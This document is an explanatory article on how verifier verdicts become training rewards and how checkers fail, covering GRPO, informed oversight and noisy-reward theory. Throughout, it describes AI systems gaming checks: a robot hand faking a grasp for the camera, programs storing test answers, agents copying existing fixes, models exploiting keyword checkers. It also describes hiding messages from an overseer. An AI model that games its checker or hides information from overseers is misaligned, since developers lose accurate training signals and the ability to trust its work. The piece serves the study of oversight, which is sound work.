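# Checking whether an AI did the intended task when its training reward depends on the check

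## How a checker's verdict becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system produces an output and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use it late in training, after a model has learned to continue text and imitate worked examples. The model then trains on its own attempts at a task, so nobody has to write an example answer as long as there is some way to judge the attempts.

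The checker, or verifier, is whatever judges the model's output. It can be a person, a suite of software tests, a list of criteria, another AI model, or a program that checks mathematical proofs. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it is in effect a rule that turns a prompt into an output. The reward is the checker's verdict expressed as a number, and training adjusts the policy to increase it. But a verdict can be wrong. If an output passes the check without doing what the developers wanted, training still reinforces it.

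### One training step

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that samples several responses to a prompt, gives each a number, adjusts the model's parameters in favour of the responses with higher numbers, and repeats. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list, and the model writes four programs. The programs differ because a language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, with some randomness in each choice. The checker runs each program on three test lists. Two programs pass all three tests and receive a reward of 1; the other two fail and receive 0. The update then makes the tokens of the passing programs slightly more probable on similar prompts, and those of the failing programs slightly less probable.

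Training runs produce too many outputs for people to read them all. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on 32 questions per step with 16 outputs each, for 10,400 steps, which adds up to more than five million verdicts. Training this way works when the verdicts are good. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, without any human-written solutions in that stage of training.

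Rewards can take values other than 1 and 0. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the reward for tasks involving software tools is the share of required criteria that an output meets, minus deductions for prohibited actions. An attempt to reach the backend of the training environment or to inject instructions sets the reward to −0.25, regardless of which criteria the output meets. Presumably the developers thought such attempts were likely enough to need a penalty.

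Training can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. Clay and colleagues showed this with a task in which a model earned reward only if its output contained a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Rewards that gave partial credit for near misses could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never showed. The same limit presumably applies to ways of fooling a checker. Some output must exploit the checker's flaw by chance, or earn partial credit for coming close, before training can make the exploit common.

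### Scoring outputs against one another

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If every attempt at an easy prompt passes, passing is no reason to change anything. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with some expectation and work with the difference, called the advantage. An older standard method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second large model to supply the expectation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which takes the expectation from the other outputs to the same prompt:

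advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The rewards for the four median programs are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it, is also 0.5. The two accepted programs get an advantage of +1 and the two rejected ones get −1. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an output gets that output's advantage, so a clumsy or mistaken line in a passing program is reinforced as much as the lines that made it pass. To keep each update small, GRPO caps how much a token's probability can usefully change and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. Some recent training recipes drop the penalty.

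Each pass gets a larger value when passes are rare. If only one program in four passes, it gets about +1.73 and the three failures get −0.58 each. In a group of 16, the size that DeepSeek-AI used, a lone pass gets about +3.87. One accepted output on a hard prompt can therefore receive a very large push, and the size of that push doesn't depend on whether the output deserved to pass. Some later variants remove the division by the standard deviation. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists one, Dr. GRPO, that does so to reduce bias, and the Nemotron runs on expert-built tasks also leave it out. The disparity is then smaller, but a lone pass among 16 still gets +0.94, compared with +0.5 for each pass in an evenly split group of any size.

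*RePO* (2025) points out that when all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the training signal. The paper treats this as wasted computation on prompts that are too easy or too hard. The zero advantages also mean that if every output to a prompt passes the check by the same trick, that prompt does not push the model back towards honest solutions.

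### Rewards from people and rewards from programs

Most rewards for language models come from two families of methods. In one of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict human judgements. The model is needed because people are too slow to judge everything themselves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated figure that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips. Making the choices took one person less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model, trained on those choices, scored all the behaviour that the person never watched. Chatbots are trained the same way, except that the reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number.

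Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gets its reward from an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. An output received 10 points if the function judged it correct and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 training prompts were school and competition mathematics problems with known answers, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. The formula in *Tulu 3* awards the points "if correct", but for a school mathematics problem the code extracts the final number from the response and compares it with a stored one. The result of this comparison usually agrees with whether the answer is correct, but when they differ, the reward depends on the comparison.

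Developers generally use RLVR for mathematics, programming, logic and instructions with testable conditions, and RLHF for qualities such as helpfulness and tone that no program can test. *DeepSeek-R1* reports this division for its later, general-purpose model, which was trained with rules for reasoning tasks and reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek-AI had found learned reward models easy to exploit in long training runs, so it kept them away from reasoning tasks and confined the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage. It built the 66,000 comparisons for its helpfulness model by asking another language model, rather than people, which of two responses was better. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports running both methods together and sending each output to whichever verifier or reward model fits its task.

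Since 2024, the word "verifiable" has come to cover more kinds of tasks and checks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes chat, safety and office work in its stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), alongside mathematics and code. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses fixed rules to check code and logic but AI models to check answers in science and mathematics, because training with model-based checkers gave results about 2% better on average than a standard rule-based answer matcher. It uses another AI judge to mark research reports against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the task. Readers therefore can't infer much about a check's reliability from the label "verifiable". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, prefers program-based rewards wherever they are available and calls them hard to game, but only "when the proxy equals the goal",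 and most checker problems arise when it doesn't.

### Verdict and intended success

Return to the four median programs and suppose that someone reads them. The first computes medians properly. The second contains the expected answers to the three test lists and returns zero for any other list. The third crashes. The fourth also computes medians properly, but it prints "3.0" where the test script expects "3". The intended task was a working median function, so each program lands in a different cell of this table:

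| | Checker accepts (reward 1, advantage +1) | Checker rejects (reward 0, advantage −1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the intended task** | Correct output, accepted: the first program | False negative: the fourth program |
| **Does not do the intended task** | Accepted error, or false positive: the second program | Error, rejected: the third program |

A correct output is one that does the intended task, whether or not it passes the check. An accepted error passes the check without doing the task, and a false negative is a correct output that fails the check. The training algorithm receives only the verdict, so every program in a column gets the same reward, and the update doesn't distinguish the first program from the second, or the third from the fourth. This one step makes stored answers more likely by exactly as much as it does proper medians, and over many steps such errors can add up.

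An output's row depends on what the developers wanted, which is sometimes less clear than it is here. When the checker accepts a response that reached the right number by a lucky guess, that response is a correct output if the developers wanted only the number, but an accepted error if they wanted sound reasoning.

False negatives also do harm, because they train a policy away from good work, but researchers generally worry more about accepted errors. *OS-Themis* (2026), which builds checkers for agents that operate graphical software, describes accepted errors as particularly damaging because they reinforce wrong behaviour. Its designers tolerate a few more false negatives to reduce accepted errors. A useful measure is the accepted-error share, the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is one half in the example. This share can be high even when a checker rarely makes mistakes.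 If 10 of 1,000 attempts at a hard task are correct, and a checker passes all 10 along with 2% of the rest, it accepts about 20 errors, so about two thirds of the outputs that training reinforces are wrong.

Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in the check instead of by doing the task. The program with the stored answers is a small example. The term doesn't imply that the policy intended to exploit the flaw. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for nearly the same thing. They give the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. They blame the task specification, since the arm had successfully learned to earn the reward it was given.

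### The robot hand that seemed to hold a ball

The best-known case with human judges comes from the same 2017 collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind that produced the backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents using people's choices between short clips instead of a hand-written reward. In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball, and the judges saw it from only one camera position. Training produced a policy that placed the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared on screen to be holding the ball. OpenAI's researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

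Three questions are easy to run together here: was the output accepted, was it correct, and what did the policy learn?

In RLHF, bad behaviour can be accepted in two ways. People can prefer a clip of it, as they did with the hand, or the reward model can give a high score to behaviour that no person has judged. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports an example of the second from the video game Pong. When human feedback stopped early in training, the reward model had to extrapolate to situations that no one had judged, and it scored them too high. The agent ended up hitting the ball back and forth indefinitely without winning or losing points.

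The behaviour was also incorrect, since the hand was not holding the ball. The judged clips did not show this, but a second camera angle would have. More judges watching the same clips would probably have agreed with the first ones, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

It is harder to say what the policy learned. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case and notes that the agent never acquired the fine motor skill that grasping requires, but this describes only what it failed to learn. The policy may have learned to hold the hand at a certain spot relative to the ball, without any notion of a camera or a judge, or it may have somehow represented the viewer. Both would have earned the same reward, and the accepted clips cannot show which it learned. The question is more pressing for language models, because they can form beliefs about what a grader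 rewards and act on them, which is known as reward-seeking. Even if the hand had really grasped the ball in every judged clip, the policy might have learned to grasp objects in general or only that ball from that starting position. Finding out which would require testing it with a different ball or starting position.

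## Why a checker can fail even when it is smarter than the AI it checks

The people who judged the robot hand knew far more about grasping than the policy had learned, but they still got it wrong because a single camera angle hid what they needed to see. Paul Christiano, first author of the paper on that experiment, had described a general form of this problem in a March 2016 blog post, *The informed oversight problem*. In it, agent A receives a task and produces an output, y. A more capable agent, B, examines y and gives it a score, B(y), and A is trained to raise that score. The true value of the output is U(y). The problem is to find a way of scoring under which A, by raising B(y), does as well on U(y) as it can.

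Imperfect scores from B can be enough for this, but B(y) has to be an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, according to Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an encyclopedia entry from the same month. "Efficient" means roughly that A can't predict in which direction B's score will be wrong. Suppose B misjudges essays by up to 0.1 either way, more or less at random. If A can't tell which essays will benefit, its best plan is still to write the best essay it can. But if A has copied an essay and B hasn't noticed, A knows that the score will be too high and that it can get the same bonus by copying again. B may be better than A at almost everything and still make errors A can predict, because "A may think thoughts B does not" while choosing y.

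The condition is slightly too lenient for systems that learn by trial and error, since it only considers what A knows. Training produced the robot hand's deceptive position whether or not the policy had any concept of a camera. B's errors must therefore be hard for training to find, as well as hard for A to predict.

### Copied books and an oracle

The standard example is plagiarism. William Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* takes a version from Christiano's post in which A has to write an original critical analysis of some topic, using a library for reference. The library is so large that B can look at only a small part of it when scoring. A copies its analysis from one of the books. B could have written something better itself, and would recognize the copying at once if it saw the two texts side by side, but it doesn't know which book to open. Having read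 the whole library would help B find the book, but being smarter doesn't help much.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar case, in which a system trained on human novels has to write an original one. Even a system much less intelligent than its human judge by most measures can disguise an existing novel with a simple rewriting scheme that defeats a text search, though a person comparing the two books would see the resemblance.

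In Christiano's toy model, greater intelligence does not help B catch A, for instance by noticing a change of style. The model gives both agents an oracle, an imaginary black box that takes a string of bits and returns another string with no visible relation to the first. In the version Saunders uses, A cheats by submitting a string to the oracle and handing over the reply as its output. B can use the oracle too, but to expose A it must find the string A submitted, and it can do no better than try strings one after another. If the strings are 40 bits long, there are about a trillion of them, so a million tries give B about a one in a million chance of finding the right one.

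### Evidence that only the guilty have

Arbital gives two kinds of examples, which call for different remedies. In the first, the AI has solved a Sudoku puzzle and submits only part of the grid, which is valuable if it belongs to some complete solution. The checker can solve the puzzle too, but if the puzzle has many solutions, most of those it finds won't match the AI's fragment, so it can't tell whether the fragment is any good. The second uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, such as SHA-256, which scrambles any input into 256 bits. The AI should submit a string that the function produces from some input beginning with 111. The checker sees the string but can't work back to the input to see how it begins.

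Both cases are easy to fix because A can justify its answer. It can show B the rest of the Sudoku grid or the input to the function, and B can check either one quickly. B only has to announce that outputs without this evidence score zero.

The second task can be reversed, so that a string is good only if no short input beginning with 111 produces it. An honest A picks a string at random, but it has no input to show B as evidence that the string is good. Steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking material, has the same structure. Taylor and colleagues imagine that A draws pictures of cats, while B has to make sure that A isn't sending messages to a third system, C, in the lowest-order bits of the image. In an honest picture those bits would be random, but a message encrypted with C's public key looks random too. Only C has the private key that would reveal the message, so B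 has to give the same score to pictures with and without messages. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor and her co-authors worked, suggests that embedding a message might take polynomial time and detecting it exponential time.

A comment below the Arbital entry points out the difference between these cases. If an output contains a hidden message, there is a short proof that it is bad, but a clean output has no short proof that it is good. The same is true of plagiarism, since nobody can attach a proof of originality to a novel, but someone with the source book could prove copying in minutes. A is best placed to provide that proof, but would lose reward by doing so. The commenter expects realistic tasks to have many arguments on both sides, and asks how B could draw out the negative ones. One attempt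 is debate, which rewards a second AI system for supplying them.

Arbital considers two other remedies. First, A could generate its random string in a way that B can verify. This would deal with the reversed function but not with very different problems. Second, B could see A's thought process along with the output, and so have all of A's information. This would satisfy the efficiency condition in general, but only if B can understand how A thinks, which first requires progress in research on transparency and on eliciting a model's latent knowledge.

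### Why paying for disclosure fails

A has information about what it did, so perhaps B can reward it for disclosing that information. Christiano suggested training A to produce a report alongside each output, to help B evaluate the output. Taylor and colleagues say the report for a story could list the works that the story copies or refers to. The simplest reward would then be B's approval plus λ times the amount that A discloses, where λ sets the weight given to disclosure.

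Suppose that B gives 0.9 to original work, and that original work has nothing to disclose. Copied work also gets 0.9 if A hides the sources, because B can't tell the difference. If A lists the sources, B's approval drops to 0.4, but A earns the full payment for disclosure:

| Output | Approval | Disclosure | Total | Total if λ = 0.4 | Total if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original work | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
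| Copied, sources hidden | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Copied, sources disclosed | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 + λ | 0.8 | 1.0 |

No value of λ separates the first row from the second. Below 0.5, A does equally well by writing original work or copying in secret, so it has no reason to prefer original work. Above 0.5, A does best by copying openly, so the reward meant to expose plagiarism encourages it. At exactly 0.5, all the options tie. Changing the formula wouldn't help if it still used only approval and disclosure, because original work and hidden copying have the same values for both.

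GRPO, the training method from DeepSeekMath, makes this worse. Suppose a group of four outputs contains one original, two hidden copies and one disclosed copy. With λ at 0.4, the disclosed copy gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58 each, so training would strongly discourage disclosure and reinforce hidden copying. With λ at 0.6, the signs flip. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, the advantages stay the same size as λ approaches 0.5 and become zero only at exactly 0.5, where the rewards tie.

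The example assumes that an honest writer has nothing useful to disclose, though in practice a writer could hand over notes and drafts. But A could fabricate those for a copied work. Someone who heard the MIRI talk evidently had a similar worry, since the published version mentions a question about whether the report would raise the same concerns as the story. It is also unclear what a report should contain. Taylor and colleagues point out that a list of literary sources would not reveal a hidden message, and that a system might commit a third offence nobody had considered. They left open what kind of report would expose all three, and how to train a system to choose good outputs and informative reports together.

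Their July 2016 agenda listed informed oversight as one of its eight research topics and distinguished it from scalable oversight, which is about supervising AI when human feedback is expensive. The plagiarism problem would remain even if feedback were free, because B could spend a day checking each story and still not find the book it was copied from.

### Saunders's proposals

Saunders tried to solve the problem with very large penalties. In *Improbable Oversight*, B needs only a method that has some nonzero chance, however small, of detecting a forbidden action. When B detects one, it imposes a penalty inversely proportional to that chance. If a copied analysis would score 0.9 and B catches one copy in a thousand, a penalty of slightly over 900 makes the expected reward for copying negative. To catch copies, B compares A's analysis with a random set of books from the library. In the toy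 model, B guesses a random string and checks whether the oracle's reply matches A's output. Saunders quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that the less certain a punishment is, the larger it must be.

The arithmetic works if A knows about the penalty and takes it into account. A commenter on *Improbable Oversight* doubted that a reinforcement learner would. It learns what to avoid from the rewards it receives, and if the chance of detection is below one in a billion, the penalty may never occur in training. According to the commenter, the number of examples needed to estimate an action's average reward is roughly the variance of the reward divided by the square of the acceptable error. For an error of 0.1, that is about 80,000 examples if B catches one copy in a thousand, and about 80 billion if B catches one in a billion. The larger number is about 15,000 times the number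 of verdicts in R1-Zero's whole training run.

The reply in the thread was that a sufficiently intelligent A could calculate the expected penalty without experiencing it. The commenter answered that a reinforcement learner acquires its goals through training, so the penalty would have to occur during training. Showing A staged examples of punished plagiarism wouldn't resolve this, since A might learn only that those particular methods get punished. This objection seems right for training methods that rely only on sampled rewards. A language model can at least read a description of the penalty, but it may not act on it.

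Large penalties also distort the choices of an honest A. In Saunders's example, A can write about Shakespeare or about an obscure blog post. So many books discuss Shakespeare that an essay on him might accidentally resemble one of them, so A chooses the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be worth more. Another commenter noted that if A expects B to mistake original work for a rare and hard-to-detect form of plagiarism, A may do better to plagiarize as blatantly as possible, because easily detected offences carry smaller penalties. The reply was that doing nothing would still score better than blatant plagiarism, and that blatant plagiarism is at least a failure everyone can see. The thread also suggests a much simpler solution when B can see which books A consulted, which is for B to read them.

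Saunders's second proposal, *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (2017), has B remember what A has told it. B scores each output using A's earlier explanations, before reading the new one, and adds the disclosure reward only for information it didn't already have. In the example above, the first disclosed copy now earns 0.9 + λ, more than any other option. If A copies the same way again, B recognizes it and gives 0.4, with no disclosure reward. Original work still earns 0.9, so from then on it scores higher than that kind of copying, whether or not A discloses the copying. A has no reason to save the trick for later, because each output counts as a separate episode.

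This resolves the conflict in the table, but Saunders lists three weaknesses. Each type of explanation earns a high reward only once, which makes explaining hard to learn. A may also learn to deceive B before learning to explain the deception, and nobody could detect the problem in the meantime. Finally, the approach doesn't address deceptions that have no general explanation. B can learn to recognize a rewriting scheme after one demonstration, but learning that one particular picture contained a message may not help with the next picture.

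Saunders also wanted to see whether neural networks would show the problem. *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes an agent that must alter data so that nobody can recover a sensitive variable from it, while changing the data as little as possible. The overseer gets half of a batch with the sensitive values attached and tries to predict the values for the other half, and the agent gets more reward when these predictions fail. The agent also has a conflicting goal, which is to hide the sensitive information in the data so that its own network can recover it. Saunders expected the agent to find an encoding that it could decode and the overseer couldn't. The agent's explanation would be a copy of its decoding network, and the agent could control how honest the explanation was by choosing how much noise to add to the copy. A commenter liked the proposal but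 thought that such copies would be of little use to an overseer without further advances in transparency.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Many researchers believe that checking work is generally easier than doing it, and some plans for supervising AI depend on this. Jan Leike treats it as a general principle in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says people are bad at finding bugs in a large code base, but if another model points to a possible bug, a person can judge much more easily whether it is real.

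Some problems in computer science are much harder to solve than to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, while checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Problems like this belong to a class called NP, in which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes". Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems can't be solved quickly, which is the conjecture that P ≠ NP. But a problem is in NP only if its answers are easy to check, so the class is little evidence about tasks in general. A slightly different question about factoring has an answer that is harder to check than to produce. Anyone can multiply two large primes and state that the result has exactly two prime factors. Confirming this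 is extremely hard without the factors and easy with them, as with the Sudoku fragment.

In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei offered a practical version of the belief in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and names five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict correlates tightly with quality, and solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task with these properties within a few years. He also says that work done in advance, such as preparing an answer key or thorough test cases, can make checking easier.

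Wei doesn't claim that checking is always easier than doing the task. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. His evidence for the "law" is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, but he notes that benchmarks that are hard to check tend not to become popular, so the sample is rather selective. The informed oversight problem mostly concerns the fourth property, a tight correlation between the check's verdicts and quality. B's verdicts on essays might correlate tightly with quality as long as nobody copies, but training could then teach the AI to copy. One of Wei's own examples, a website like Instagram, has the same weakness, because a layperson can quickly see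 whether the site works but not whether it leaks its users' passwords.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that checking work is not always easier than producing it. His simplest counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. Critics replied that this compares producing one easy example with judging all the hard ones. A customer who wants a program that stops can ask for one that obviously does, and send back anything obscure. The defence of Wentworth's position is that a checker has to deal with whatever arrives, including work designed to mislead it, and the customer won't send back a program that seems to stop but doesn't.

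In training, sending work back means giving it no reward until it comes with adequate evidence. This is a good policy for Sudoku fragments and for much software, where an honest A can learn to write in a way that B can follow. It is useless for original novels, because even an honest A can't provide evidence that its novel is original, so B would have to reject every novel. The critics' reply therefore succeeds only for tasks where A can show that its work is good. The halting example is open to that reply, so it is probably not Wentworth's best.

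The same exchange included more ordinary cases. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the work that went into it. One side objected that this is true only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything. The other side answered that people can delegate work safely enough if fraud has a meaningful chance of being discovered. Whether that is enough for training depends on what happens when the checker misses a fraud, because a policy is rewarded for every fraud that goes undetected, while an employer can dismiss a fraudster after one discovery.

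The two sides also disagreed about why few examples of uncheckable flaws are known. Such flaws may be rare, or people may not notice them because they are uncheckable. One participant suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to recognize, then ten hours, then a hundred. The same participant had looked at results from a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious C code. Laypeople could understand the tricks fairly easily once someone had pointed them out. This is decent evidence for Leike's principle about confirming a reported bug, but it doesn't show that anyone can confirm that no bugs remain.

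Wentworth restated the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), using household goods as an example. He expects that if he researched his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to remove. Manufacturers have little incentive to fix these flaws because buyers don't know to look for them. He thinks that people who delegate AI safety research to AI will get flawed work for the same reason. He describes Christiano as believing that checking is generally easy and such flaws are exceptions. In the discussion that followed, Wentworth gave the example of C code written by a contractor. Formal verification tools can check the code against a specification, but stating exactly what one wants can take as much work as writing the code.

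Some readers had the opposite experience with popular products. When they studied the products more closely, they found clever ideas they would never have thought of. One reader argued that a buyer doesn't need the best possible refrigerator, only one that is worth more than it costs, and that civilization depends on people deferring to others in this way. Another objected that "which refrigerator is best for me" isn't a computational problem, so the theory of NP doesn't apply to it. Wentworth's evidence is mostly his own impression of consumer goods, and he conceded that testing it properly would be expensive. But the refrigerator example does show a further difficulty, which is that the buyer doesn't fully know what U is. In the oracle and Sudoku examples, B knows exactly what U is and lacks only a fact about y.

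### The claim that coding agents have reversed the asymmetry

In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team argues that for AI agents that write software, reliably checking a sophisticated solution is now harder than producing one. Producing solutions has become easier as models reason better and the software around them improves, but the team gives two reasons why checking stays hard. People can't fully state what they want until a bad result shows them what they left out, and training widens the gap between what they want and what the check measures.

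It also compares checkers by how easily they scale, how much of the user's intent they capture, and how well they resist exploitation. According to the paper, unit tests scale and are fairly hard to exploit, but they capture only a small part of the intent. AI judges scale and capture more of it, but a model that keeps getting stronger can exploit them. Human experts capture intent well and are hard to exploit, but there are not enough of them.

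A footnote cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. The theorem doesn't fit the argument well. Like Wentworth's halting example, it concerns procedures that must work for all programs, and it leaves open whether a reviewer can check a particular program or ask for a clearer one. The theorem also held when people found checking easier, so it can't explain a reversal.

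The reversal is more convincing as a claim about time and effort. An agent can now write in minutes what used to take a programmer days, while a person reads code about as fast as before. If AI does the checking too, that also takes less time and effort, and the comparison becomes less clear. But finding out what the user wanted doesn't get any easier, and that was the problem with the refrigerator.

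The paper also contains a real case of plagiarism. Its training tasks come from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public projects, so the agent can sometimes find the existing fix instead of working one out. In about 4% of attempts, the agent retrieved material that contained the solution. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. The tests examine only the finished code, so working code passes whether or not the agent copied it. To catch the copying, the Qwen Team had to look at what the agent did, including the files it opened and the commands it ran. The team doesn't expect any such monitor to stay effective, and argues that developers will have to keep rebuilding their checkers as the models improve.

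## What a checker's mistakes do over the course of training

Copying was rare in the Qwen Team's runs. A rare trick may stay rare, or training may make it the policy's main way of passing the check. The outcome depends less on the checker's initial error rate than on whether its errors are random or ones the policy can learn to cause.

### Random mistakes and how to correct for them

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, note that a rule-based checker may reject the fraction 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3, and that an AI judge may accept a wrong solution because of a single misleading token. They treat all such errors as noise. The checker accepts an incorrect output with probability ρ0 (the false-positive rate) and rejects a correct one with probability ρ1 (the false-negative rate), whatever the output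 looks like.

Let c be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, and let R be the reward, also 1 or 0. A correct output earns 1 − ρ1 on average and an incorrect one earns ρ0. One formula covers both cases:

average R = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) × c

Solving for c gives a reward that is right on average:

corrected reward = (R − ρ0) ÷ (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

If ρ0 is 0.1 and ρ1 is 0.2, an accepted output gets a corrected reward of 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets about −0.14. These rewards average 1 for correct outputs, which are accepted 80% of the time, and 0 for incorrect outputs, which are accepted 10% of the time. The checker still makes as many mistakes, and their effects cancel only over many outputs. If the two error rates add up to nearly 1, the divisor is close to zero and the corrected rewards become very large, so the averaging takes far more outputs.

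Cai and colleagues also offer a version that reweights the terms of the update and needs only ρ1. They estimate ρ1 during training by having a small language model recheck outputs that the rules rejected. This version was more stable when errors were frequent.

The simple correction has no effect in GRPO, which scores each output against its group. Subtracting ρ0 from every reward also lowers the group's mean by ρ0, and dividing every reward by 0.7 also divides the standard deviation by 0.7, so the advantages are unchanged. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) therefore replace GRPO's divisor with an estimate of the spread that error-free rewards would have had, in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They tested this with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model reached 78.4% accuracy with exact rewards and 75.7% when 20% of wrong answers passed and 10%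 of right answers failed. With those errors, accuracy was 75.4% using the simple correction, as the cancellation would suggest, and 77.9% using the new divisor.

They also measured the error rates of existing reward models on labelled examples and corrected for them. One of these models accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. Correcting for this raised another small model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%.

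### When random mistakes only slow training down

The divisor in the corrected reward, 1 − ρ0 − ρ1, is known in statistics as Youden's index, or J. It is the acceptance rate for correct outputs minus the acceptance rate for incorrect ones. A perfect checker has a J of 1, one that decides by coin toss has a J of 0, and one that accepts incorrect outputs more often than correct ones has a negative J.

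Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that the sign of J decides whether training succeeds. Under GRPO, the average advantage of correct outputs exceeds that of incorrect ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If b is the probability that the policy answers a prompt incorrectly and η is the learning rate, then

rate of change of b = −η × (J/σ) × b² × (1 − b)²

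Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. So if J is positive, b falls towards zero, and noise that leaves J positive only slows the fall. If J is negative, b rises towards 1, and if J is zero, b has no tendency to move. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as the equation predicts. A positive J is easy to achieve. One reward model that El Mansouri and colleagues used for code accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of right ones, and its J was still 0.24.

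El Mansouri and colleagues prove instead that training settles at a lower accuracy with noisy rewards than with exact ones. The results differ because theirs includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which the equation above leaves out. With the penalty, training stops where the push from the reward balances the pull back towards the reference, and noise weakens only the push. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a test of the more optimistic prediction on GSM8K, in which the loss of accuracy persisted even with much more computing power. So random errors probably lower final accuracy somewhat in practice, but they don't turn training in the wrong direction unless the checker is worse than chance.

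All this assumes that every wrong output has the same chance of passing, but a test suite either always passes a given program or always fails it. With a false-positive rate of 10%, one wrong program in ten passes every time the policy writes it. Training can make those programs more common, which raises the false-positive rate and lowers J. If the suite accepts all correct programs, J can never drop below zero, however many of the policy's programs are wrong, so a positive J at the start is little reassurance.

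### Mistakes the policy can learn to cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built repeatable errors into a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the true answers, so they could track the models' real accuracy throughout training. With an exact checker, two models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters went from about 20% to about 90% correct. Random checker errors delayed this improvement but had little effect on final accuracy.

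Repeatable false negatives also only delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to evade the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic. Training rewards a policy for avoiding whatever makes the checker reject correct work, and once the policy avoids it, the rewards are accurate again.

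Repeatable false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, accuracy improved for a while and then stalled. By about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly everything, so the outputs in a group usually received the same reward and the model had little left to learn from. Another checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly". The model began its answers with that word and kept doing mostly sound arithmetic, but its accuracy again stalled below the level it could have reached. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero. The model had learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented result.

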